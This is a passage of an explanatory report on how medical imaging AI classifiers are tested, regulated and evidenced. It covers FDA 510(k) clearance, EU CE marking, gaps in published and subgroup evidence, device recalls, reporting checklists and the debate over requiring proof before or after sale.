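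The proof covers a simplified case with a single yes-or-no feature, and the radiotherapy hospital is hypothetical. The proof applies mainly to models that predict the future. Treating a patient can't change whether a tumour was present on the day of the scan, so a classifier that detects existing disease is less affected. But many imaging models predict survival or response to treatment, and testing their accuracy can't replace comparing patients treated with and without the model.

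### What set the helpful systems apart

The colonoscopy software and the two mammography programs each supported one decision that doctors were already making. A better answer led directly to a useful action, such as removing a polyp or calling a woman back for a biopsy. Most classifiers are published without a stated decision for them to support, so it is unclear what a hospital would do differently after using them.

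The mammography programs also had far better data than the typical published model. Vara's developers trained and tested it on more than two million images, with labels that included biopsy results, and set its thresholds on separate data representative of German screening. Transpara's developers used more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Both studies took place within national screening programmes, so the patients came from the population in which the software would later be used.

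Good integration is not enough, though. CAD also fitted into the radiologist's routine, had official approval and came with extra payment, but it still didn't help. Modern software is more accurate, which surely explains part of the difference, and how the hospitals used it may explain another part. CAD marked mammograms for a single reader, while the Swedish programme used the AI score to assign two readers to the riskiest mammograms, and the German one showed its alerts only after the radiologist had decided.

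These systems differ from most published models in several ways, so comparing them can't show which differences mattered. Companies will also tend to run large studies on the products they expect to succeed, so it's risky to assume that similar software would do as well.

Some Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, says in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* that there is "a rather low bar to get started", because a region mostly has to connect the software to its existing systems. She has also called for tested tools and continuous monitoring. A clinic that buys a different program or has less experienced radiologists can install its software just as easily, but it can't count on getting the same results as MASAI.

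## What do regulators and journals demand before use?

Publishing a classifier requires approval from a journal's editors and reviewers but not from a regulator, and most published models go no further. A company that wants to sell diagnostic software has to satisfy a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices in 2025. Researchers published thousands of papers on medical AI that year.

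### Clearance by comparison

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II (moderate risk) and class III (high risk). Most AI devices are in class II and reach the market through a route called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). In a 510(k) submission, the company must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technology and test results.

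A company that wants to sell software for marking nodules on lung scans can pick a nodule program the FDA has already cleared, called a predicate, and show that its own is as safe and effective. The next company can then use the new program as its predicate. No company in this chain has to show that patients live longer. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in evidence can pass down the chain, because many predicates never went through rigorous clinical validation.

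If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, the company can file a de novo request showing that the device is safe and effective. Class III devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

US law exempts some software that helps doctors make decisions, and the FDA loosened its policy on such software in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the looser policy doesn't cover tools that analyse the image itself, so image classifiers don't benefit.

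### What imaging software has to show

The FDA sets specific requirements for software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancer. Its rule in the eCFR, *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, requires the company to show that doctors read images better with the software than without it. The company must also test the software alone and include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with other diseases or images from different machines, to estimate performance in each. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail. The rule doesn't require evidence that the software improves patient outcomes.

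The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives advice on testing software that marks suspicious spots. A company can run a prospective trial in clinics, but the FDA accepts that this may be impractical for a rare disease. If six women in 1,000 have breast cancer at screening, a trial needs about 20,000 women to include 120 cancers. The company may instead collect stored images with a much higher share of cancers and have a group of doctors read them with and without the software. If the same doctors read the same cases in separate sessions, the FDA recommends waiting at least four weeks in between so that they don't remember the images.

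The FDA recommends a measure from the ROC curve, such as the AUC, as part of the main analysis, with sensitivity and specificity as secondary results. It recommends calculating sensitivity and specificity from the doctors' actual decisions, such as whether to call a woman back, rather than their confidence ratings. This avoids part of the problem Mallett and colleagues found in the bowel study, where AUCs depended on a few ratings.

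The FDA also warns that doctors will probably read scans differently in a study with so many cancers than they do in practice. That warning is worth taking seriously because early mammography software did well on test sets but not in clinics.

Technical tests may be enough for a simple measuring tool that doesn't detect or diagnose anything, according to RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Software*, a handbook chapter for people who prepare regulatory submissions.

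Updating a model after sale can require another FDA submission. Since 2022, US law has let companies include a predetermined change control plan in their submission, stating what they intend to change and how they will check the result. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

### The CE mark

A CE mark is a manufacturer's declaration that its product meets European Union rules. For medical devices, those rules are in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in 2021. The MDR puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so the manufacturer can't certify it alone. A notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a national government, examines the technical documents and clinical evaluation and decides whether to issue a certificate. Earlier rules let companies certify much of their low-risk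 software themselves.

To get a CE mark, a company needs clinical evidence for the product's intended use, and it must keep collecting data after the product goes on sale. It doesn't need a predicate. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial intelligence in radiology* that the public can't see the clinical evidence, so a hospital often has only published papers to rely on.

The same is largely true in the United States. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* links to a public summary for each device, but says the summaries leave out most of what a company may have submitted. A study that finds no evidence in these summaries therefore does not show that the company had none.

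### The evidence behind marketed products

Antonissen and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed papers on all 173 CE-marked radiology AI products in an independent register in March 2023 and compared the results with a similar search from 2020.

| Best published evidence for the product | 2020 (100 products) | 2023 (173 products) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 34% |
| Technical performance or accuracy | 18% | 35% |
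| Effect on doctors' decisions, patients or costs | 18% | 31% |

The published evidence has improved. Among the 85 products in both searches, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%, though this comparison leaves out products that had left the market. A product counts in the last row if just one study showed that radiologists read better with it, even if nobody followed the patients. Only 16% of the papers added since 2020 were prospective, and 45% were independent of the company that sells the product. The search ended before the Swedish and German mammography studies came out.

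Products can remain poorly tested even as more papers are published. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 studies that tested 252 commercial radiology products on outside patients. Of these products, 135 had only one such study, while one chest X-ray product had 34.

Walston's team examined whether the products work equally well for different groups of patients. Only 77 of the 545 studies gave both the number of patients and the product's performance by sex, age or ethnicity. These covered 52 products, so hospitals have no such figures for about four in five products. Company funding made no clear difference.

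An overall figure can hide a large gap between groups. In the published studies of that chest X-ray product, average sensitivity was 84%, and 47% of the patients were women. If women also make up 47% of the patients with disease, the lowest sensitivity for women that fits the overall figure is

1 − (1 − 0.84) / 0.47 = 66%

This is the extreme case, in which the software misses no men, and nothing suggests that the product performs this way. But for a group that makes up 14% of the patients, the same calculation gives a minimum of zero, so the overall figure rules out almost nothing. Many studies are also too small to test for differences between groups afterwards. Walston and colleagues estimated that 14 of 21 tuberculosis datasets had too few patients to compare men with women.

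Public records on US devices have similar gaps. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* covers 692 devices authorised up to 2023. The public documents gave detailed results of performance studies for 46.1% of the devices and linked to a scientific publication for 1.9%. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a later set of 903 devices. The documents described a clinical performance study for 505 (56%), reported that there was none for 218 (24%), and lacked the information for the other 180.

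Documents for approved products in Japan seem no more transparent. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found none that gave a product's performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

### Do untested devices fail more often?

A recall is a company's correction or removal of a device that has a fault or breaks the rules. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with its recall records. Companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

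Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (plausible range 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch early, but these companies may also sell more units, so more customers can notice a fault.

Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in the raw numbers. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But the kind of device mattered more. Companies had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, such as a scanner, and only 2.1% of standalone software, which is how companies sell most image classifiers.

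When Ren's team accounted for several such differences, the gap narrowed. For a typical radiology product that includes hardware, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The plausible ranges, 1.6–16.8% and 1.2–12.7%, overlap almost completely. The link between missing evidence and recalls is therefore plausible but weak. The two teams also drew on largely the same list of devices.

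A low recall rate is also poor evidence that the software is accurate, because someone has to notice a fault before a company can recall the device. If a program misses a few more cancers than radiologists did without it, hospital staff may never find out.

### What the checklists ask

Journals can't inspect a model the way a regulator can, but many ask researchers to follow a reporting checklist. The right checklist depends on the stage of the research.

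| Checklist | When it applies | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Any study of AI on medical images, especially early ones | Where the images and labels came from, how the researchers split the data and chose the final model |
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome | The patients, the sample size, the full model, calibration and fairness between groups |
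| STARD-AI | Measuring a finished model's diagnostic accuracy | How patients entered the study, the reference standard, the threshold and the errors |
| DECIDE-AI | First small studies in live clinical use | How doctors used the tool, what went wrong, and any changes to the software during the study |
| CONSORT-AI | Randomised trials | The software version, how staff handled poor images, and who acted on the output |
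| PROBAST+AI | Judging a prediction model study, often for a review | Whether the patients, measurements, outcomes or analysis could have biased the result |

Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge a study's methods, while the other five list what researchers should report. The reviewers of COVID-19 models used its predecessor, PROBAST, to rate bias.

It is hard to show that the checklists have changed practice. Roberts and colleagues found that 215 of 254 deep learning papers on COVID-19 left out at least one of eight basic CLAIM items. Sulaimanov and colleagues found that all 91 neuroimaging studies they reviewed from 2025 met CLAIM or TRIPOD-AI only in part. The two reviews used different standards, so they can't show a trend. Full compliance in the second also required comparing the model with human experts where that applied, which many otherwise careful studies didn't do.

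In Walston's figures, which cover many years, the odds that a study reported how many patients belonged to each group rose by about 6% a year. The odds that it reported performance in each group, which is harder because it takes a larger sample, rose by an estimated 4% a year, but that rise could easily be due to chance. Neither figure isolates the effect of checklists.

Even perfect compliance wouldn't make a study sound. A paper can fully report that its COVID-19 images came from adults and its control images from children under six, but the model will still be useless. Researchers who trained on Kaggle's brain tumour images and tested on its official test set could also describe the split exactly without knowing that most of the test images had copies in the training set. Sulaimanov and colleagues rated 85 of the 91 studies they reviewed as having a low risk of leakage, but they could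 judge only from the papers' own descriptions.

A complete report still helps readers find a study's flaws. The dispute over the Kaggle stroke data began when people asked where the records came from, and it ended in several retractions. Checklists would probably do more good if journals also asked for the code and a list of the patients in the training and test sets, so reviewers could check the split themselves.

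### Proof before sale, or after?

In October 2025, Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review. Under its proposal, a company with one cleared product of this type could launch similar ones without a submission, but would have to monitor them after sale and tell users more about them (Radiology Business, *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*). Harrison.ai argued that US review is burdensome and ill-suited to software that changes quickly, and that companies often offer American hospitals a reduced version of their product (AuntMinnie, *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*).

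Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the proposed exemption. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) agreed that the petition identified real difficulties but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026.

Its best argument was companies' track records. Over several years, the agency had put on hold every submission it eventually cleared under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. The reasons always included problems with the performance tests or their results, and many of the companies already had a cleared product. This shows that experience with one product hadn't taught companies to test the next one to the FDA's satisfaction. It doesn't prove that the products were unsafe, since a hold may mean only that the FDA wanted more data.

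The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice a faulty program by looking at the images. In breast screening, a doctor often can't tell whether an alarm is right without a biopsy, so patients would have to undergo biopsies before anyone found the fault.

The case against strict rules is still serious. In MASAI, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. If a programme that screens a million women a year had to wait a year for such software, its radiologists would find about 1,400 fewer cancers at screening in that time, although some of those would have been harmless. But if the programme adopted software like the early mammography aids, which added 2.9 biopsies per 1,000 mammograms, it would carry out about 2,900 more biopsies a year for little or no gain. The harm from waiting depends on whether the software works, which nobody knows until someone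 tests it properly.

Strict rules may also keep products off the market. Companies introduced 44 new CE-marked radiology products in 2020, 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute the decline to both the MDR, which made certification longer and more expensive, and a crowded market that investors were losing interest in, but they can't separate the two effects.

The cost of a reader study burdens small companies more than large ones, which can spread it over more sales. Strict rules may therefore favour large firms, but lighter rules can too. Harrison.ai's exemption, for example, would have helped companies that already had a cleared product, while newcomers would still have had to file.

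If testing moves to after the sale, hospitals have to do more of it. They would need to collect the true diagnoses, which takes a screening service months or years, and a small clinic may never see enough cases. Their patients bear the risk in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly judged rules could delay patients' access and discourage investment, but adds that rules can be wrong "in either direction".

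As a compromise, Lee and colleagues suggest that US clearance should expire unless the company supplies confirming data. That would let a useful tool reach patients early and make the company pay for the later study. It would work only if the FDA were willing to withdraw a product that hospitals had come to rely on. Congress has asked the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee how AI devices perform once they are in use.
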